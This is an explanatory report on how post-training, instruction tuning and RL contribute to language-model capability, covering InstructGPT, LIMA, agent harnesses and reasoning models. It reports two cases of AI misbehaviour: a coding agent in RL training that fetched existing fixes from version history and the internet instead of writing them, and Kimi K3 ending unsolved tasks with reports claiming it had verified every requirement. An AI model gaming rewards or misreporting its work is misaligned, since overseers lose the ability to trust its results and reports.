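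The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters slightly preferred the outputs of the model trained only on the 13,000 demonstrations. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

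Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the models had not just learned the tastes of the 40 original raters. The preference for InstructGPT also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which were less likely to favour InstructGPT.

These results don't show that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was more capable in general. Raters judged how well a response served the person who wrote the prompt, and most prompts asked for a piece of writing rather than the solution to a hard problem. The RL training that raised these ratings also made the models worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the declines, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, and on translation from French.

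### Does post-training only select a style?

OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that so little training could not have taught it much. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment, the paper's word for this kind of post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model.

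To test this, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from online forums and similar sources and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 test prompts, raters preferred the resulting model, LIMA, to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Raters judged LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%.

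Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the models' probabilities. They had a tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, respond to 1,000 prompts. At each position in the responses, they gave its base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose rankings differed most between the two models mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The researchers then gave base models a system prompt and three carefully styled examples instead of fine-tuning them. Some of these models matched or surpassed their tuned counterparts in ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

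The token percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they don't measure how much each changed token matters. At every position, the base model saw the text that the tuned model had already written. Once a response begins with "People went to the moon", a base model will probably continue with the explanation, so changing the first few tokens can turn a useless response into a useful one. In a calculation, one wrong digit can spoil an otherwise identical solution.

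Most of this early evidence also came from judgements of chat responses, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They fine-tuned several base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, and found that accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

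where b is a constant fitted to each curve. This held for mathematics, coding and questions that require combining two facts, and less regularly for instruction following. They then sorted the mistakes on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as they added more.

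Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's data and the other on mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of GSM8K right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time. Someone relying on preference would have concluded that the wrong training set was better, and the case for the hypothesis rests mostly on preference evaluations.

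In their last experiment, they wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended, and put the relevant fact in the prompt. On questions that required a further step of reasoning from that fact, the base model got 34 right, and a version first fine-tuned on older two-step questions got 71. Post-training had improved the model's use of information that it could not have learned in pretraining. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the question format, since the two kinds of question were so similar.

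These results don't fit the strong version of the hypothesis, that post-training only selects a style. But rising accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning creates ability from nothing, because more examples may also help a model apply methods it already knows. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations. They used only supervised fine-tuning, and whether RL adds reasoning ability is a separate dispute, which this report discusses under reasoning models.

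Part of the disagreement is about the word "superficial". In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a paper from 2025, researchers counted as superficial whatever a base model could gain from retraining only its final linear layer. This was enough for safe, non-toxic responses, but left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge need not be easy to reach through that layer to be present in the model. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

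C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, and its length includes all of them in compressed form. No one can compute the shortest length exactly, so a working program gives only an upper limit on it. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. With nothing added, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

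This supports a more modest hypothesis, that pretraining supplies most of the information behind a good score. The hypothesis is also compatible with the critics' view, because the last few points can require a far larger program than the first fifty. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%, compared with 82.8% for the post-trained version. Post-training made good performance easier to reach and also raised the best score. However, the developers included GSM8K training data in post-training, so some of the higher score reflects training on the test task.

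### What the base model contributes

A small amount of post-training achieves more on a stronger base model. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned different base models, the model that was better at a task beforehand stayed ahead as the number of examples grew, so it needed fewer examples to reach any given score. Larger models in the same family also gained more from additional examples.

Newer studies often measure instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on web text in chronological order, saving a copy at the end of each year. They also made a fine-tuned version of each copy. Averaged over IFEval's four scoring variants, the results were:

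| | Copies from 2013–2020 | Copies from 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| **Fine-tuned model** | 27.3% | 30.8% |

Further pretraining did not help the base model follow instructions, but it made the same fine-tuning more effective. Fine-tuning added 3.2 points to the earlier copies and 8.5 to the later ones, an interaction of 5.3 points. The later copies were trained on both more text and newer text, so the table can't separate the two effects. It also covers a single training run, and much of the fine-tuning data consisted of IFEval-like requests.

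The base model may have earned some of its 22% to 24% by accident, since a rambling continuation can happen to meet a word limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got 26.6% on IFEval from Olmo 3 7B with random weights by adapting it to the test. After pretraining, the best score they reached by adapting it was 68.5%. For SmolLM3, the best score rose from 49.6% with the base version to 70.5% with the post-trained version, although the developers had again used training data for the test in post-training.

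Learning to follow precise instructions also seems to take more examples than LIMA's success would suggest. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares several methods of selecting the best examples from a fine-tuning set. The selected subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set gave the best IFEval score in all four settings. A model may need training on many kinds of constraint, even if a few examples can teach it to sound like an assistant.

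How much earlier post-training matters depends on the training that follows it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports applying RL, with a program checking the constraints, to both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. RL raised the tuned version's IFEval score from 74.7% to 89.1%. The base version reached 87.8% without the earlier tuning. The paper gives no starting score for the base version because that model had no chat template, the fixed format that marks where a user's request ends and the response begins. This problem is common in comparisons of base and tuned models. A test designed for an assistant has to add a format for the base model, which can change the score, as it did on MMLU.

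Base models have also become more like instruction-tuned models since GPT-3. In tests described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every question without a template, while Llama and DeepSeek base models tried more often with a template than without one. One likely reason is that recent pretraining data contains conversations with AI assistants, copied from the web or added on purpose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' output can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. If a model was trained on such data, its most likely continuation of a prompt is a helpful answer more often than GPT-3's was, so pretraining data deserves some of the credit for instruction following that would otherwise go to post-training.

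One way to remove this influence is to use only old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned it on either 1,000 or 287,860 examples whose responses came from documents of the same period. They report that the tuned models performed comparably to other historical models whose developers had used modern language models in tuning. All these historical models are weak by current standards, but the result suggests that a base model can learn to respond to instructions without having seen conversations with an AI assistant. The pretraining text did include court proceedings and dialogues, in which people usually answer questions.

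## Tool use: agents trained by acting and being scored

A chat model such as InstructGPT finishes its task in one response. An agent makes many tool calls in a row, each depending on the results of earlier ones, so a mistake in the third call can spoil the thirtieth. Developers now train models for this by letting them act and scoring the outcome. This often produces large gains, but their size depends heavily on the harness used to measure them.

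### What tool use demands beyond knowledge

Fixing the leap-year bug from the first section takes knowledge of how dates work. The agent also has to write each call in the exact format the harness accepts, decide when to run a test and when to rely on existing knowledge, and read the output correctly. It has to detect and repair anything its own edits break, and it has to keep working until the task is complete and then stop.

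Ordinary text covers these demands unevenly. The web is full of code, structured data and software manuals, so pretraining data contains many examples of valid formats. It also contains many error messages with explanations, posted on forums. But text rarely shows the decision to consult a tool, because writers usually don't record when they look things up. Published code and articles are mostly finished versions, which leave out the author's mistakes along the way. Documents also end when their authors have no more to write, which is a poor example of stopping once a test passes.

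The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes its coding agent as limited less by model size than by a shortage of reproducible environments, checkable rewards and good records of agents at work. Developers have to produce these themselves.

Even strong models still fail at these steps. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of agent runs from 2026. The OpenHands harness ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs for this reason, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 was repeating an edit request that lacked the text to insert. In another harness, 34 runs hung because their final command never returned and neither the harness nor the model had set a time limit. Kimi K3 also stopped work on hard tasks it had not solved. Of 45 such tasks in a third harness, 35 ended with a report that it had verified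 every requirement.

Recovering from errors seems to matter a great deal. In a closer reading of 20 runs, Li and colleagues found that agents responded to errors with a diagnosis or repair 81% of the time in successful runs and 56% of the time in failed runs.

### One round of training

*Agent Lightning v1.0*, a training system from Microsoft and three universities, offers a well-documented example. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, used it to train a coding agent from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. A round of training goes as follows:

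1. The system picks a task from SWE-smith, a public collection of bugs planted in real Python projects.
2. It starts a sandbox, an isolated copy of the broken project in which the agent can run commands safely.
3. The model works on the bug report through a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, while a proxy between the two records every token.
4. When the agent finishes, a program runs the tests for that bug.
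5. The attempt earns a reward according to whether the tests pass, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
6. After several attempts at the same task, an algorithm called GRPO compares their rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

The comparison gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes every token the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. Nobody labels the call that caused a failure, so sensible calls in failed attempts become less likely too. But those calls also occur in successful attempts, so over many tasks the useful ones should become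 more likely.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The tasks therefore have to suit the model. He and colleagues ran the starting model four times on each candidate task, dropped the tasks it always solved and kept about 5,000 with mixed results. They added 1,000 it had always failed, to keep the set from being too easy.

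During training, the agent found ways to fetch the correct code instead of writing it. It searched the project's version history for the fix and downloaded the original source from the internet, so the researchers hid the history and blocked most network access. Without such measures, a rising reward may mean only that the agent has become better at finding existing solutions.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this training raised the model's score from 41.8% to 56.4%. Chance alone would move each score by roughly two points, far less than the improvement. The training used about 6,000 tasks and no supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining stayed the same, so the 14.6-point gain measures what this RL stage added. It doesn't measure the effect of post-training as a whole, because a model that could already solve 41.8% of these tasks had very probably been through some post-training.

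RL procedures also differ in how they treat attempts that the harness splits. When a harness summarises its context or starts a helper agent, one attempt can become several training samples, 2.4 on average in the study by He and colleagues. If a successful attempt (reward 1) becomes three samples and a failed one (reward 0) stays whole, the mean reward is 1/2 when the algorithm counts attempts but 3/4 when it counts samples. He and colleagues compared three ways of handling split attempts, and the best scores on held-out tasks were 35.0%, 33.1% and 38.2%. Each was run only once, so some of the spread may be chance, but two laboratories could apply nominally the same RL to the same model and differ by a few points because they handle split attempts differently, a detail that neither would think to report.

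### Copying examples and learning from one's own mistakes

Developers can also teach tool use by supervised fine-tuning on records of a stronger model solving tasks. They usually keep only the successful records, so the student mostly sees situations that a competent agent reaches, and its own mistakes soon lead to different ones. An agent that chooses a sound call 98% of the time makes 50 calls without a mistake in only 36% of attempts (0.98^50). In the other attempts, it has to continue after a mistake, from a situation the examples may never have shown. RL trains the agent in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and also uses failed attempts, which fine-tuning on successes discards.

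In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the two stages one after the other. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 892 records of a stronger model's successful attempts, then applied RL on 343 everyday tasks, such as reading email or updating a support ticket.

| | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ClawEval, all three attempts succeed** | 14.3 | 21.7 | 31.7 |
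| **ClawEval, at least one of three succeeds** | 39.8 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| **QwenClawBench** | 21.8 | 32.1 | 33.7 |
| **MCPAtlas** | 12.4 | 23.6 | 28.1 |

On ClawEval, fine-tuning did more to help the model solve new tasks (12.3 points on the second row), while RL did more to make success reliable (10.0 points on the first). This is consistent with RL mainly strengthening behaviour that already works some of the time. But RL always followed fine-tuning and used additional tasks, so the table can't show how either method would have done alone with the same effort. Yu and colleagues also report that RL improved self-checking and the completion of long plans but left error recovery weak. This counts against the simple argument for RL, whose main theoretical attraction is that it gives the model practice in recovering from mistakes.

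Fine-tuning on example runs can also beat RL. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to handle very long documents by writing code that passes pieces of the text to further model calls. RL on a set of synthetic practice tasks raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 46.1 to 52.9. Fine-tuning instead on about 9,500 example runs of those tasks, most of them produced with hints about a good strategy, raised it to 58.5. The model passed work to further calls in 45% of its runs after RL and in 97% after fine-tuning. Examples can show a model a strategy that RL could reinforce only if the model happened to try it.

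Some developers combine the two methods. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the team gave its agent hints on tasks it had always failed, which raised its pass rate on them to roughly 20%. The team then regenerated the solutions without the hints and used those as training examples. It also inserted faults, such as missing software and truncated output, so that the examples would show the agent recovering from them.

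### The same RL in four harnesses

The experiments so far don't show whether an agent has become better at the work or at using a particular set of tools. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Polar*, using an Nvidia system that can train a model inside an unmodified commercial harness because it only intercepts the calls to the model. They trained Qwen3.5-4B four times from the same weights, with GRPO and the same 293 repair tasks, but in a different harness each time. But they then tested each model on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

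| Harness | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Codex** | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| **Claude Code** | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| **Qwen Code** | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| **Pi** | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The first row alone suggests that RL made the model seven times as good at repairing software, while the third row, a gain of three tasks out of 500, suggests that it did almost nothing. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's familiarity with the harness. Codex is OpenAI's harness, with its own conventions for calling tools and submitting changes, and the Qwen model had not been trained for them. Qwen Code comes from the model's own developer.

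The scores before training support this explanation. The same weights solved nine times as many tasks in Qwen Code as in Codex, so the model could already repair the code, but the Codex interface limited it. Even after gaining 22.6 points, the Codex-trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses. Most of the gain therefore seems to be recovery of performance the model already had in other harnesses.

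Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, since Pi and Qwen Code started within half a point of each other and Pi gained ten times as much. With 500 tasks, though, chance could account for a good part of that difference. More seriously, Xu and colleagues tested each trained model only in the harness it was trained in. Testing the Codex-trained model in Pi as well would have shown whether it had learned something about repairing software or only how to use Codex.

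Rewards during training are an even poorer guide. In Claude Code, the average reward rose from 28.8% at the start of training to 67.0% at the end, while the benchmark score rose by only 4.8 points.

### Swapping the tools

A gain in tool use may come from skill, familiarity with one interface, or both. To separate them, researchers can replace the tools with others that do the same things in a different form, then test both the model from before training and the one from after. They need to test both because the new tools may be easier or harder to use. Any gain that remains with the new tools is skill the agent can use elsewhere, while the rest depended on the original interface.

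Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, ran this test in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. They trained agents with 13 tools and then tested them with two other versions. To move to a drawer, an agent had to write:

- `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` with the original tools
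- `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` with the renamed tools
- `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` with the regrouped tools, which combined the 13 into five

The prompt always described the current version. The researchers also varied the harness. The minimal one gave a single line of description per tool, while the rich one explained each tool at length, listed the tools that would work at that moment and stated what the agent was carrying. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, averaged over three random seeds:

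| Harness | Tools at test | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Original | 7.4% | 55.6% | 48.2 |
| | Renamed | 7.9% | 54.3% | 46.4 |
| | Regrouped | 13.5% | 2.7% | −10.8 |
| **Rich** | Original | 29.0% | 77.9% | 48.9 |
| | Renamed | 26.3% | 74.8% | 48.5 |
| | Regrouped | 35.8% | 53.0% | 17.2 |

With the original tools, training seems to have added about 48 points in either harness. Renaming the tools hardly changes this gain. Regrouping them eliminates it in the minimal harness, where the agent ends up worse than before training, and leaves about a third of it in the rich harness. A test that only renamed the tools would have missed both losses.

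The agents' calls show what went wrong. Kim and colleagues looked at agents trained with another algorithm, GiGPO. The agent trained in the minimal harness still tried to move to sensible places, but it wrote calls such as `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, using a tool that existed in neither version. With the regrouped tools, 81% of its calls were invalid. The agent trained in the rich harness formatted 96% of its calls correctly, though many of those requested actions that were impossible at that moment.

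An agent whose score collapses when its tools are swapped may still plan well but be unable to express its plans through the new tools. The gain that survives the swap is better read as a minimum estimate of what the agent learned. A short period of further training with the new tools would show how quickly the rest of the gain returns.

The size of the drop also varies with the algorithm. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same situation, which helps it assign credit to individual steps. In the minimal harness, it reached 81.0% with the original tools and 33.2% with the regrouped ones, which was still well above the untrained model. A richer harness didn't always help more. With GRPO, an intermediate harness performed better than the rich one after regrouping, at 63.6%. These results come from small models in a simple simulated world, and the rich harness took its list of workable tools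 directly from the simulator, which a real deployment could rarely do.

In the same experiment, the interaction depends on what counts as "the same post-training". If it means running the same recipe in each harness, the scores are 7.4% in the minimal harness and 29.0% in the rich one before training, and 55.6% and 77.9% after it. By the formula in the first section, the interaction is 77.9 − 55.6 − 29.0 + 7.4 = 0.7 points, so the effects of training and harness very nearly add up. But when Kim and colleagues put the weights trained in the minimal harness into the rich one, the score was 55.4%. The rich harness's extra information had added 21.6 points to the untrained model's score but now added nothing, and the interaction is −21.8 points. The rich harness therefore helps a developer who can retrain the model in it, but not a customer who can change only the harness.

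### Training for more than one interface

One remedy is to vary the interface during training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that a single fixed harness leads to "interface overfitting". The team randomised tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates without changing what the tools did, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising one set of names.

Evidence on training across whole harnesses is mixed. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that an agent trained with several related versions of a harness outscored agents trained by other methods, both in its original harness and in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it had not trained in. However, its scores were lower in those two than in its original harness.

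Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found much less. They trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from four harnesses, using two ways of comparing rewards. Average scores in those harnesses rose by 0.48 and 0.77 points. In a fifth harness, not used in training, scores changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, both indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, scores in the best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by 7.13 points. But the model solved only about 6% of the tasks, and it trained on a fixed set of recorded attempts, so it couldn't practice on the new mistakes it made as it changed. That practice is supposed to be the advantage of RL over copying. The result is therefore only weak evidence against training a stronger model on fresh attempts from several harnesses.

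Other researchers accept the dependence and train the model and harness together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a second model rewrites the tools during RL and keeps a change only if it helps. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this beat plain GRPO by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Because the resulting model and harness are fitted to each other, measuring how much each contributed requires testing the model with another harness and the harness with another model.

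### RL with and without a harness

A harness can also affect whether training carries over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on short versions of six long-document tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In one condition, the model had no harness and received the whole document in its prompt. In another, it worked in a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which stores the document outside the prompt and lets the model write code to search it, split it and pass the pieces to fresh copies of itself.

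Without a harness, the model often earned a higher reward on the short training tasks than it did with one, but the improvement carried over poorly to long documents. With the harness, the model learned more slowly, and its scores on long documents rose roughly in step with its scores on short ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a longer document only means more pieces, each of which still resembles something the model can already handle. Part of the difference may also be because some documents exceeded the normal input length of the model without the harness, and the researchers had to extend it.

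The gains carried over less to eight harder benchmarks that did not share the training tasks' structure. In the harness, RL on the short tasks raised the average score from 46.1 to 48.5 for the stronger Qwen3.8-27B and from 15.3 to 22.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second gain only brought Qwen3-30B-A3B about level with the 22.6 it had scored on the same benchmarks without the harness, before any of this training.

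## Reasoning models: large gains on an almost unchanged base model

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them mainly by RL on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Capability scores rose quickly over those months, and later disclosures suggest that hardly any of the rise came from better pretraining.

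The evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's record of base-model loss beside capability scores for the finished models. RL comes after the loss measurement and can't affect it, so the two numbers together give a rough division between pretraining and everything later. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists the figures:

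| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The public scores are close to these. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* puts the first GPT-4o at 128, and Epoch AI's list of frontier models puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

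The loss fell by 0.002 from GPT-4o to o3. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, so the drop is equivalent to roughly one month of pretraining progress. The score on Epoch AI's scale rose by 22 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, gives a rough estimate of the gain from better pretraining. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the fall in loss, o3's better base model accounts for less than one point of its 22-point gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to RL. Mowshowitz concludes more broadly from the same record that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the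 shift to reasoning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually shows the least it will be capable of, but not the most.

The three scores fill three of the four cells in the two-by-two table from the first section. GPT-4o has the older base model without reasoning training (127), GPT-4.5 has the better base model without it (137), and o3 has roughly the older base model with it (149). The fourth cell would be GPT-4.5's base model with o3's post-training. If the gains from the two changes added up, that system would score 159. A higher score would mean that the better base model had made RL more productive, but OpenAI has published no such system. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but its post-training is newer than o3's, so it can't fill the fourth cell.

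The base models may have differed despite their equal loss. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and mid-training on worked mathematics could make a base model a much better starting point for RL while barely changing how well it predicts that code.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a different text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgraded version (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering. The first gain of 2.9 points came without long reasoning or a measurable change in pretraining, and the next gain of 7.6 points came with long reasoning.

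### The computation spent on each answer

Other things besides RL changed between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI (2025) announced that, in developing o3, it had increased both RL training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when used by another factor of ten. It had also used RL to teach the model when and how to call tools, and the model could crop or rotate images as part of its reasoning. OpenAI ran its published tests at high "reasoning effort", a setting that lets the model reason for longer.

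The last item is part of evaluation. A tester can raise a reasoning model's score by allowing it more tokens, without changing its weights. If the newer model also gets a larger token budget, the comparison overstates the improvement from training, because some of the gain came from the extra tokens.

This happened with an early version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024. It scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, compared with 32% for o1's best published result. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the cheaper o3 setting used more than 10 times as much computation as o1's cheapest, and the expensive one more than 1,000 times as much. The expensive setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. The chart did not show o1 and o3 at the same cost. OpenAI had also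 fine-tuned this o3 for ARC-AGI, but not o1.

The chart's logarithmic horizontal axis made the difference in computation easy to miss. On such an axis, a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Forethought observes that running a model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer also gives a nearly straight line for scores between about 20% and 80%. A rising line therefore doesn't show that the model reasons well. Better evidence would be a steeper line, a higher ceiling, or a higher score with the same computation.

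OpenAI later compared o3 with o1 at equal cost on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and o3 did better across the range of costs. More computation per answer therefore can't explain all of o3's lead over o1. But the comparison leaves out GPT-4o, and the step from GPT-4o to o1 accounts for 15.5 of the 22 points. A fair test would give GPT-4o the same budget as o3, perhaps by sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

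People disagree about whether rising budgets explain progress more widely. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that they probably don't explain most of it. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning straight from the base model

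OpenAI has released neither o3's base model nor its training recipe. DeepSeek published a comparison that is easier to interpret. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first.

A short prompt asked the model to reason first and then answer. The reward had two parts:

- **Accuracy.** A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran tests on a piece of code.
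- **Format.** The model earned credit for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It also avoided a learned reward model like InstructGPT's, because a model under long training may find ways to get high scores from it without solving the problem. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, which researchers also used for the coding agents in the previous section.

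During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Pretraining was unchanged, so the 55-point gain in single-attempt accuracy came from the RL stage. Some of the early improvement may have come from learning to finish and properly present an answer, which base models often fail to do.

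R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward included no bonus for length. Longer reasoning let the model check results and try other approaches, which made correct answers more likely, so RL reinforced it. Part of the growth came from the RL algorithm, GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

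Comparing models at equal computation can hide some of the gain from RL, for example by limiting a model to 500 tokens when RL trained it to use 5,000 well. But if a tester only raises the effort setting, the extra tokens are a change in the evaluation, and a fair comparison should remove them. Plotting both models' scores over a range of token budgets, up to no limit, covers both cases because it shows the gain at equal token use and the gain when each model uses as many tokens as it normally would.

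R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added supervised examples and further rounds of training to produce the released model, R1, so the simple comparison applies only to R1-Zero.

### Does the trend bend at the first reasoning models?

A single pair of models may be unusual, so Epoch AI looked for the change across the whole field in its April 2026 study. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is capability and t is time:

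| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| **Single line** | a + bt |
| **Reasoning split** | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| **Line with an optional break** | a statistical criterion decides whether to bend it once |
| **Slowly accelerating line** | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| **Quadratic** | a + bt + ct² |
| **Power law** | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| **Exponential** | a + b e^(ct) |
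| **Hyperbolic** | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit past data better, whether or not it describes the trend. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. The analysts also prepared the data in four different ways and checked whether removing individual observations changed which curve predicted best.

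The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures. It gave reasoning models a one-off jump and the two to three times steeper trend mentioned in the first section. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure taken alone, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it changed abruptly.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. It allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent RL training has not concentrated on. If better base models had caused the acceleration elsewhere, we would expect to see some here too. This exception is only mild evidence for RL, because WeirdML V2 has about a year of data from before reasoning models and a change in slope could have gone undetected. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming,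 where programs can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks without such checks.

The timing can't narrow down the cause any further. RL with checkable answers rewarded long reasoning, long reasoning used more computation per answer, and the better results gave developers a reason to invest more in RL, so a laboratory that adopted one of these changes soon had all three. The estimated dates are also imprecise. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that growth in the ECI sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview between those dates. Either the April estimate is a few months early, or something else, perhaps RL without long visible reasoning, had already begun to help.

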